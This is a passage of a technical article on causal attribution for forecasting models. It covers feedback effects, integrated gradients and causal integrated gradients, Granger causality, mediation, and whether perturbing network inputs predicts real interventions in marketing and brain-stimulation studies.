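The 0.2 is the effect of a pulse, a single extra alarm after which the factory runs as usual. Managers more often make lasting changes, such as lowering the threshold that sets off an alarm. In the chain above, the distinction makes little difference, because one extra alarm every day eventually leads to 0.2 extra replacements a day.

Feedback makes the distinction important. Suppose that each replacement sets off two alarms on average while engineers calibrate the new part. One alarm then leads to an average of 0.5 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 further alarms, each of which leads to another 0.4. Counting the original, there are 1/(1 − 0.4) = 1.67 alarms on average, and these lead to 0.33 replacements.

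| Change | Extra replacements |
|---|---|
| One extra alarm, then no further change | 0.33 in total |
| One extra alarm every day, with feedback | 0.33 a day |
| Total alarm rate held one a day higher, without feedback | 0.20 a day |

In the last row, someone fixes the total number of alarms, so calibration can no longer add to it. The direct effect of an alarm on replacements is zero in every row. If each replacement set off five or more alarms, each alarm would lead to at least one more alarm on average. The expected number of events in the cascade would then be infinite, and the inverse would no longer give that number.

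Feedback can also shrink an effect. Let X be a drug dose and Y a patient's response, both measured as deviations from their usual levels, and suppose that the doctor reduces the dose after a strong response:

Y(t) = X(t−1) + noise

X(t) = −0.5 Y(t−1) + noise

One extra unit of the drug raises the response by 1 at the next step. The doctor's adjustments then lower it by 0.5 two steps later, raise it by 0.25 two steps after that, and so on. These changes add up to 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67. If the doctor instead kept the dose one unit higher at every step, the response would stay 1 higher. The forecast of Y has a gradient of 1, which is correct for the next step and for a sustained one-unit increase, but not for the cumulative effect of a single extra unit.

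Real interventions may fit neither pattern. *Causality, mediation and time* (Aalen, Røysland and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of someone who stops smoking and later relapses. The decision to stop starts a process instead of fixing a variable at a value. The paper also describes an intervention that switches off one link in a system. In the factory, engineers might stop responding to alarms, which would change the 0.5 to 0 without changing the alarms themselves.

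Gao and colleagues' ATE uses yet another contrast. When they insert an occurrence of the cause, they put it at the far edge of the window. In their Hawkes simulations, where the window is 15 units long, an event adds 0.06 to a rate at first but only about 0.006 after 15 units. Their average therefore combines the removal of possibly several recent events with the addition of one whose influence has mostly decayed.

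### Causes that act together

Suppose a safe opens only if two people turn their keys, and a tank stays full if either of two pumps is running. Let xᵢ be 1 if key or pump i is in use and 0 otherwise. The function x₁x₂ gives whether the safe opens, and x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ gives whether the tank stays full. Both functions equal 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

On the straight line from the baseline to (1, 1), both inputs equal α. The gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂ = α for the safe and 1 − x₂ = 1 − α for the tank. Both gradients average ½ as α goes from 0 to 1, as do the gradients with respect to x₂.

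| | Loss from removing x₁ | Loss from removing x₂ | Loss from removing both | IG for each input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, x₁x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tank, x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Removing one input at a time overcounts the joint causes in the safe example, since the two losses add up to 2 for an output of 1. In the tank example, it misses both causes. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined, meaning that it has several causes, each sufficient alone. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes overdetermination as ubiquitous in biological and artificial neural networks. Mueller warns that interpretability methods based on single interventions will systematically miss the causes of overdetermined outcomes.

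IG's scores add up correctly in both cases, but they are identical for the safe and the tank. A user who sees 0.5 and 0.5 cannot tell whether removing one input would change the output completely or not at all. The losses in the table distinguish the two cases, as long as the user also removes both inputs together. A score of 0.5 still shows that an input matters, which helps explain why CAUSE did so well on synergy data, where two event types had an effect only in combination.

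Granger tests have a similar problem with redundancy. In the first section's worked example, X drove Y and the Granger gain was 0.69. Adding a third series that copies X with an error of variance 0.01 and has no effect on Y reduces the gain to 0.01, although raising X by 1 still raises Y by 1. With the copy available, leaving X out raises the forecast error variance only from 1 to 1.0099. If the copy were exact, the gain would be zero and the test would show no link from X to Y.

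An exact copy of X is also a counterexample to Angelis and colleagues' theorem. X has a direct effect on Y but does not Granger-cause it given the copy, and none of their three assumptions excludes this case. Like Wang and colleagues' theorem, theirs also needs the condition that each series can vary while the others stay fixed.

One remedy, from *Redundant variables and Granger causality* (2009), is to group redundant series and test the group as a whole. A pairwise test, which leaves out the other series, would also reveal the link from X but can miss joint causes. For example, let X₁ and X₂ be independent coin flips with values 1 and −1, and let Y be their product one step later. Neither series alone helps to predict Y, but together they determine it. *Synergy and redundancy in the Granger causal analysis of dynamical networks* (2014) therefore recommends using both kinds of test. Some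 links that appear only in the pairwise test reflect redundancy, while others are indirect and should be discarded.

### Direct effects when nobody can set the mediator

A mediator is a variable that carries an effect from a cause to an outcome, as inspections do in the factory. Researchers usually define a direct effect as the effect of changing the cause while setting the mediator to a fixed value. The factory could do this by scheduling inspections regardless of alarms. Aalen and colleagues argue that the definition makes less sense when nobody could set the mediator this way.

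Their main example is combination drug therapy for HIV. Treatment lowers the amount of virus in the blood, which helps the immune system recover, but it may also have benefits that do not depend on the virus. To measure those benefits by the usual definition, doctors would have to treat patients while keeping the virus at its untreated level. This would be unethical, and even if they managed it, the procedure would probably alter the patient's condition in other ways. Researchers instead look for indirect evidence, such as patients whose immune cells recover although the amount of virus does not fall.

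Aalen and colleagues conclude that interventions reveal causal structure but do not have to define it. When an intervention that sets the mediator is inconceivable, they suggest treating the system as a set of physical processes and defining the direct effect as the part of the flow that bypasses the mediator. To calculate it, they split the outcome into two copies, one receiving only the direct flow and the other only the flow through the mediator.

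In the simplest version, the cause rises by Δ and stays there. It pushes the mediator up at a rate of aΔ and the outcome up at a rate of cΔ, while each unit of the mediator adds b to the outcome's rate of increase. After time t,

direct effect = c t Δ

mediated effect = ½ a b t² Δ

If a = b = 1 and c = 0.5, the two effects are equal at t = 1, but by t = 4 the mediated effect is four times the direct effect. The direct share of an effect can therefore depend on how long one waits to measure it.

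This approach lets researchers discuss direct effects without imagining impossible experiments, and it fits how biologists describe pathways. But the calculation works only if the true mechanism is linear and the model describes it correctly. A good forecast does not establish these conditions, and an incorrect division is hard to show without an experiment on the mediator. Aalen and colleagues also accept that no effect is absolutely direct, because more detailed knowledge could always reveal intermediate steps.

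Odd Aalen later worked on an alternative that reintroduces interventions. Mogensen and colleagues imagine splitting the treatment into one component that acts only through the mediator and another that acts only in other ways. Statins, for example, might have one component that lowers cholesterol and another that reduces inflammation. The two always occur together in existing data, but a future drug might contain only one.

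The factory could try this with real alarms. Suppose each alarm also goes to an automatic ordering system, which directly triggers 0.05 replacements. An alarm sent only to the engineers would lead to 0.2 replacements, one sent only to the ordering system would lead to 0.05, and an ordinary alarm would lead to 0.25. This definition makes the direct effect testable without controlling the inspections, but only if the two components can be separated.

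### Causal integrated gradients

Ordinary IG gives the alarms no credit because the network does not use them. Michiels and colleagues published causal integrated gradients (CIG) in October 2026 to give credit to such upstream causes. The user supplies a graph of which inputs cause which. CIG visits the same points as IG, on the straight line from the baseline to the input, but divides the credit differently. It treats each input as a function of its causes plus a remainder:

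x_j = c_j(causes of x_j) + remainder

A second model learns the functions c_j from data. The part of an input's movement that its causes explain earns credit for the causes, and only the remainder earns credit for the input itself. For input i, the score is

CIG_i = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂x_i) (∂x_i/∂α) dα + Σ_j ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂x_j) (∂c_j/∂x_i) (dx_i/dα) dα

The first term is the direct part, in which ∂x_i/∂α is the movement of the remainder. The sum over the inputs that x_i influences is the indirect part.

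In the factory, let the forecast be 0.4 replacements for each inspection, and let each alarm explain 0.5 inspections. On a day with four alarms and three inspections, the alarms explain two of the inspections. With a baseline of zero, the scores are:

| | IG | CIG | Fall in expected replacements if someone sets it to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Inspections | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
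| Sum | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

CIG gives each alarm its total effect, 0.2. But it gives the three inspections only 0.4 in total, although cancelling them all would prevent 1.2 replacements. The scores could not all equal the intervention effects, because those effects add up to 2.0 while the scores must add up to the forecast of 1.2. CIG meets that constraint by moving credit from the inspections upstream to the alarms.

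The graph must not contain loops. Time series can still include feedback, because giving each value at each time its own node turns a loop into a chain. In its basic form, CIG also passes credit back only one step. If a worn bearing had caused the alarms, it would get no credit for its effect on replacements through alarms and inspections. An extended version passes credit back two steps, the most the current software supports. CIG always satisfies completeness, but it can give a nonzero score to an input the model ignores.

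Michiels and colleagues first tested CIG on simulated data with 100 to 1,000 inputs, where they could calculate the effect of setting each input. For inputs with no causes of their own, CIG ranked the effects almost perfectly. Causal Shapley values, which also use the graph, came close but took much longer to compute, and IG did far worse. CIG also did best across all inputs. The main test used the true functions c_j, but learned functions did about as well when the graph was correct. The test compared only rankings, so it does not show that the scores have the right size.

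The second test used a simulator to generate the activity of 2,548 genes in each of 10,000 cells. A model predicted how far each cell had developed, and the task was to find the transcription factors (proteins that switch other genes on or off) that drove the simulation. CIG found them more reliably than the other methods, but it had the simulator's own regulatory network as its graph, while IG had no graph. The researchers answer that CIG's scores also tracked the changes in each cell, which the graph alone could not do.

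For real data, they used 24,562 blood cells, some of which had received interferon-β, a protein that triggers an immune response. A network predicted which cells had received it. The causal graph came from a database of known gene interactions, from which they removed 399 of 12,136 links to eliminate loops. CIG ranked transcription factors that respond to interferon higher than IG did, with an enrichment score two to three times as large. IG was better at finding the genes whose activity changed most. The researchers had identified the responsive factors by applying another algorithm to cells from the same dataset, so this test did not involve switching any factor off.

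None of these tests used a sequence model. An event stream would add a difficulty, because an alarm can determine whether an inspection occurs at all, while CIG describes how one input changes the value of another.

CIG also takes as input the causal graph that the methods in positions one and two are meant to discover. A user could get the graph from one of those methods, such as the transformer in position two, but errors in the graph would carry over into the scores. When Michiels and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into the graph, removing or reversing links made CIG perform worse, while adding false links did almost no harm. A graph with too many links is therefore safer than one with too few. In a time series, the order of events prevents most reversals, so missing links are the main danger.

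## Third dispute: does changing the model's inputs predict changing the world?

Causal integrated gradients requires a causal graph, which most users lack. A simpler approach is to change one input to the trained network, leave the others alone and record how the forecast changes. Such experiments are easy to run because a network accepts any input, including doses that no doctor would prescribe. But the results apply to the real system only if it would respond to the change as the network does, which experiments on the network alone cannot establish.

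### An average causal effect for network inputs

An early method of this kind comes from Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*. They treat the network as a list of equations, in which one can set an input x_i to a value α. The average causal effect of doing so is

ACE(x_i = α) = E[y | do(x_i = α)] − baseline

where y is the network's output and E averages over the other inputs. The baseline is the average of the first term over all values in the input's range. Some recurrent networks feed their outputs back in as later inputs, so a change to one input also alters those that follow. For these networks, the researchers set the input to α in every training sequence, let the network generate what comes next, and estimate the average output from the altered sequences.

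Some researchers prefer averaging to integrated gradients (IG) because an input's IG score depends on the other inputs. For the function *y = ab* with a baseline of (2, 2), the IG score of *a* is 3.5 when *b* is 5 and 51 when *b* is 100, although *a* is 3 both times. Averaging over *b* gives *a* the same score in both cases, but it also hides a real difference. Raising *a* by 1 adds 5 to the output when *b* is 5 and 100 when *b* is 100.

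Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested the method on artificial sequences of 10 to 15 numbers, each belonging to one of two classes. The first three numbers lay around +1 in one class and around −1 in the other, and the rest were noise around zero. A small recurrent network learned to classify the sequences with 98.94 per cent accuracy.

| | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
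| Average causal effect | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0 |
| IG | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Predictions that changed after replacement, out of one million | 1,956 | 9 | 0 |

The last row shows the results of their check on the scores. They replaced one number at a time with noise around zero and counted how often the predicted class changed. Replacing the third number never changed it, so they concluded that the network ignores that number. If the three numbers determine the class, as they assume, then the third number still affects the class in the system, even though it doesn't affect the network's prediction.

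The check leaves room for doubt about the network, however. Each of the three numbers nearly reveals the class by itself, so any one of them may be able to make up for another. The second number had the largest average causal effect, yet replacing it changed only nine predictions. The third might also matter once the first two are gone, and replacing one number at a time cannot show this. The researchers blame IG's score of 0.20 on correlations between the inputs, but a nonzero IG score means the output responds to the third number somewhere on the path from the baseline to the input.

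The numbers do not strictly cause the class either. In the program that generated the data, a coin flip chose both the class and the centre of the three numbers. Changing a number afterwards would not change the class, so zero is the correct intervention effect on the system, and the two positive scores are wrong as measures of that effect.

A test on real flight data has a similar weakness. Chattopadhyay and colleagues applied the method to a plane that landed on a slippery runway and found that acceleration, pitch and roll strongly affected the network's forecast of sideways acceleration up to seven seconds later. They note that this agrees with the flight recorder report. But the runway may have been a common cause of all these movements, and nobody changed one of them to see what would happen to the others.

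### Two readings of one model

Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on their transformer. They raised each input by one standard deviation, measured the average change in the forecast and compared it with the attribution for that input. They describe the changes and attributions as highly correlated, especially on linear data, but don't report a correlation coefficient.

In a linear network, the agreement between attribution scores and the effects of changing the model's inputs follows from arithmetic. If an input has weight w and standard deviation s, raising it by s changes the forecast by ws. The attribution score is the average absolute value of the input times the gradient, which is about 0.80|w|s for a Gaussian input centred on zero. The score is therefore proportional to the size of the forecast change for any w, including one that reflects a hidden common cause.

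The problem appears in the three systems from position two, which a hidden shock made indistinguishable. In each, the best forecast has a weight of 0.5 and the standard deviation of X is 1.41.

| Real effect of raising X by 1 | Attribution | Change in forecast if X rises by one standard deviation | Change in the real Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.56 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

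Both columns that describe the network are constant, while the real response differs in every row. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the attributions describe the transformer, but it adds no evidence about the system because it only measures the same model a second time. Wang and colleagues had the simulator that produced their data, so they could have raised the same values in it and compared the results, much as Math did for seq2cause.

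They suggest that the two measures agree better on linear data because the transformer learned the causal structure more accurately there. Curvature could also be a reason, because the gradient of a curved function can differ from the effect of changing the input by a full standard deviation, even if the network is perfect.

### Same forecasts, different responses

Marketing mix models forecast sales from past spending on each advertising channel. Companies also use them to divide their budgets, which requires knowing how sales would respond if spending changed. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Forecasting Is Not Attribution*, argue that a low forecasting error is no evidence that a model can predict that response.

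Their reason is that the error depends only on histories that occur. Removing one channel's spending can produce a history that never occurs, and two forecasters that agree on every history that does occur may disagree on this one, as f₁ and f₃ did when one input changed alone. Many models also report a graph of which channels influence sales, but a model can forecast well while making little use of that graph, by relying on past sales or on channels that rise and fall together. Wang and Liu call this failure attribution bypass.

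To detect it, they replace the history of one series with zeros, with its average or with the same series from another shop. They then run the forecasts forward and record how much every other series changes. Ranking all pairs of series by the size of this change gives a list that they can compare with the true links. Their score is

(AUPRC − π) / (1 − π)

where AUPRC is the area under the precision–recall curve and π is the share of pairs that are real links. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.

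They applied the test to simulated data in which only some channels influenced sales. In their forecaster, one series can affect another only through links in a graph that the user supplies.

| Graph supplied to the forecaster | Forecasting error | Agreement with the true links |
|---|---|---|
| True graph | 0.004 | 0.807 |
| Learned links that recur across repeated selections | 0.004 | 0.091 |
| Strongest learned links, with the true number of links | 0.005 | 0.077 |
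| No links | 0.004 | −0.005 |
| All possible links | 0.004 | −0.047 |

A company choosing among these models by forecasting error could barely distinguish them, and might pick the one without links, in which advertising cannot affect sales. In another simulated setting, the most accurate forecaster had an error of 0.158 and an agreement score of −0.051, while a forecaster with the true graph had an error of 0.428 and a score of 0.874.

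The design of the forecaster accounts for part of this contrast. Without links, changing one series cannot affect another, so the score must be near zero. With the true graph, influence can travel only along real links, which almost guarantees a high score. The last row of the table is a better test because the forecaster must learn which series matter. But it averages the signals from all linked series equally, which makes it hard to single out a few real causes. An ordinary transformer can weight its inputs separately.

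Wang and Liu propose a two-stage remedy. They first learn the graph with a deliberately limited forecaster, so that the model cannot reduce its error by bypassing the graph. They then freeze the graph and train a stronger forecaster that has to use it. This protects a correct graph, but it does not fix errors made in the first stage. In the second setting, the learned probabilities were so high that a cut-off of 0.5 kept all 110 possible links. When Wang and Liu swapped in the true graph without retraining the forecaster, its score rose from −0.044 to 0.894, while the error barely changed (from 0.336 to 0.360).

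The learned probabilities contained some information: they ranked true links above absent ones with an AUC of 0.75. But when only the strongest links were kept, as many as the true graph contains, the agreement score rose to just 0.13. The remedy therefore works well only for a user who already knows the graph. Wang and Liu do not present their scores as causal effects, and they ran all of these attribution tests on simulated data. The tests also compare only where influence flows, not how much sales would respond. A company could check the response by changing its spending in some randomly chosen regions and comparing the results with the forecasts.

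### What undisturbed recordings leave out

Brain researchers can check attributions against real interventions by stimulating one site with an electric current and recording what happens elsewhere. This response is an intervention effect, unlike MemeTracker's hyperlinks, which were only a stand-in for the true links.

A perfect forecaster of undisturbed brain activity could still fail such a check. García Alanis, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics*, explain why with a simulated system whose state x changes at the rate

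dx/dt = −(ax³ − cx − d) + bu + noise

Here u is an outside input, such as a stimulating current, and b determines how strongly the system responds to it. In an undisturbed recording, u is always zero, so b does not affect the data.

Let a = c = 1 and d = 0, so that the state settles near −1 or +1. If we ignore the noise, a steady input u can push the state from −1 to +1 only if bu is greater than 0.385. An input of 0.3 leaves a system with b = 1 close to −1 but moves a system with b = 2 to the positive side. Without input, the two systems behave identically, so recordings made without input can't distinguish them, however long they are.

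Even without hidden common causes, changing a model's inputs may not predict the effect of an intervention that never occurs in the training data. Hospital records include the doses that patients received, so a network can at least learn what tends to follow each dose. But a resting brain scan is recorded without any stimulating current, so someone who raises a region's activity by one unit in the model does not know how much current would do the same in a patient.

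### Virtual and real brain stimulation

*A Graph Neural Network Framework for Causal Inference in Brain Networks* (2020) changed one region's activity in the input to a model that forecasts brain activity, and interpreted the change in the forecast as that region's influence. *Mapping effective connectivity by virtually perturbing a surrogate brain* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared the results of such an experiment with the effects of real stimulation.

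Researchers trained a small network for each of 800 people, using scans of that person at rest. Each network predicted the next activity of 360 brain regions from three consecutive measurements. The researchers then raised one region's activity in the input and recorded how the predictions for the other regions changed. For a small increase, this amounts to computing the network's gradients, so the method is closely related to gradient-based attribution.

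The real responses came from 613 people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains. Doctors stimulated one site at a time and recorded the electrical response at others. The networks never received these data, and the patients came from a different study than the 800 people in the scanner. The researchers averaged over the people in each group and compared the two maps of influence.

| Comparison | Correlation |
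|---|---|
| Network's responses and a simulator's responses to the same changes | 0.95 |
| Network's responses and real responses to stimulation | 0.33 |
| Ordinary correlations between regions at rest and real responses to stimulation | 0.20 |

The networks contained some information about real interventions, more than ordinary correlations did. But a correlation of 0.33 explains only about 11 per cent of the variance, compared with 4 per cent for the ordinary correlations. Luo and colleagues call the match strong and conclude that their map accurately reflects how stimulation spreads. Both claims are too generous, because most of the variation remains unexplained.

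The figure might be higher if the scans and the stimulation came from the same people. The scans also track slow changes in blood oxygen, while the electrodes record fast electrical responses. On the other hand, nearby regions tend to be active together and to respond to each other's stimulation, so part of the correlation may reflect distance alone. The method did better than Granger causality on simulated data, but on the real stimulation data it was compared only with the ordinary correlations.

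Researchers are already considering medical uses. *Toward Optimizing Thalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Cortical Modulation* (2026) applies the approach to stimulation of the thalamus, a hub deep in the brain, and *Artificial intelligence as a surrogate brain* lists virtual surgery as a possible application. These uses depend on predictions for one patient and one site, and a correlation between group averages does not test such predictions.

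### Granger causality and stimulation in monkeys

Nejatbakhsh, Fumarola and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the effect of micro-stimulation on macaque prefrontal activity*, tested Granger causality against the effects of electrical stimulation in the same animals. They recorded activity from a grid of 96 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys while the animals sat awake in the dark. From these recordings, they computed four versions of Granger causality and transfer entropy for pairs of electrodes. Later they sent a weak current through one electrode for 120 milliseconds and measured how much the activity at each of the other electrodes changed from before the current to after it.

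If Granger causality predicted intervention effects, electrode pairs with a clear response to stimulation would have had higher scores at rest. None of the five measures showed this in both monkeys. One version did reproduce the general decline of the response with distance from the stimulated electrode.

Another method, convergent cross-mapping, tests whether X drives Y by trying to reconstruct X from Y's history, which should contain traces of X if it does. In both animals, its scores were higher for pairs that responded to stimulation, even after the researchers removed the effect of distance. Undisturbed recordings can therefore contain useful information about interventions. This is compatible with the argument about the missing b, because one can predict which sites will respond most to a given current without knowing how strongly they will respond.

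The researchers also tried all the methods on simulated networks of neurons. Scores from cross-mapping correlated with the effects of stimulation at 0.50, and scores from the simplest version of Granger causality at 0.32. The Granger correlation was statistically significant, yet the method failed in the monkeys. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues attribute the failure to strong feedback, nonlinear dynamics and unrecorded inputs shared by several electrodes. Arrays like theirs often record less than 1 per cent of the neurons in a circuit, so hidden common causes are almost certain.

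The study used only two monkeys, and the researchers were testing a method they favoured. They measured responses only after the current had stopped, to avoid electrical interference, so the immediate effects are missing. Still, the result is a warning against using Granger links to choose where to intervene. It does not refute position one, whose supporters claim only that the links help prediction. The study did not involve attributions on a neural network, which might capture the nonlinear dynamics better but would still lack the same unrecorded inputs.

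### Training on interventions

If undisturbed data cannot determine how a system responds to an outside input, the obvious remedy is to include interventions in the training data. García Alanis and colleagues tested this with 60 simulated systems of the kind described above. They trained one network on undisturbed behaviour and an identical one on behaviour under varying inputs. For each of 20 new systems, they froze the network and adjusted only three numbers describing that system.

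With two to five measurements from the new system, the network trained on interventions predicted responses more accurately. Those measurements didn't include the test pulses, although the network's earlier training had included most of the pulse strengths. Part of the advantage could have come from training on unusual states, because an input pushes a system into states it rarely reaches by itself. When the researchers separated the two factors, varying the input without covering more states gave about half the error of covering more states without varying the input.

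The simulation was an easy case because the networks received exact rates of change instead of noisy recordings, and each system had a single, fully visible state. Given more measurements, a simple equation of the correct form did about as well as the pretrained network.

Real data offer some support. García Alanis and colleagues cite a model of the mouse visual cortex that other researchers trained on several animals' responses to visual stimuli. After a little training on a new mouse, the model predicted responses to kinds of stimuli that were not in its training data. The experimenters chose the stimuli, so the training data already consisted of interventions.

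Of the studies of real brains described here, only the one by Luo and colleagues tests something close to an attribution, and none tests IG. A direct test could follow the design of *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025), which used a model that processes images and does not forecast. The researchers matched sites in the model to electrodes in a monkey's brain by comparing their responses to 4,000 images. They then simulated stimulation in the model, chose the sites with the strongest predicted effect on behaviour, and stimulated the matching electrodes. To test attributions, researchers could compute scores for a sequence model, write down the expected effects, and then intervene on some inputs with high scores and some with scores near zero.
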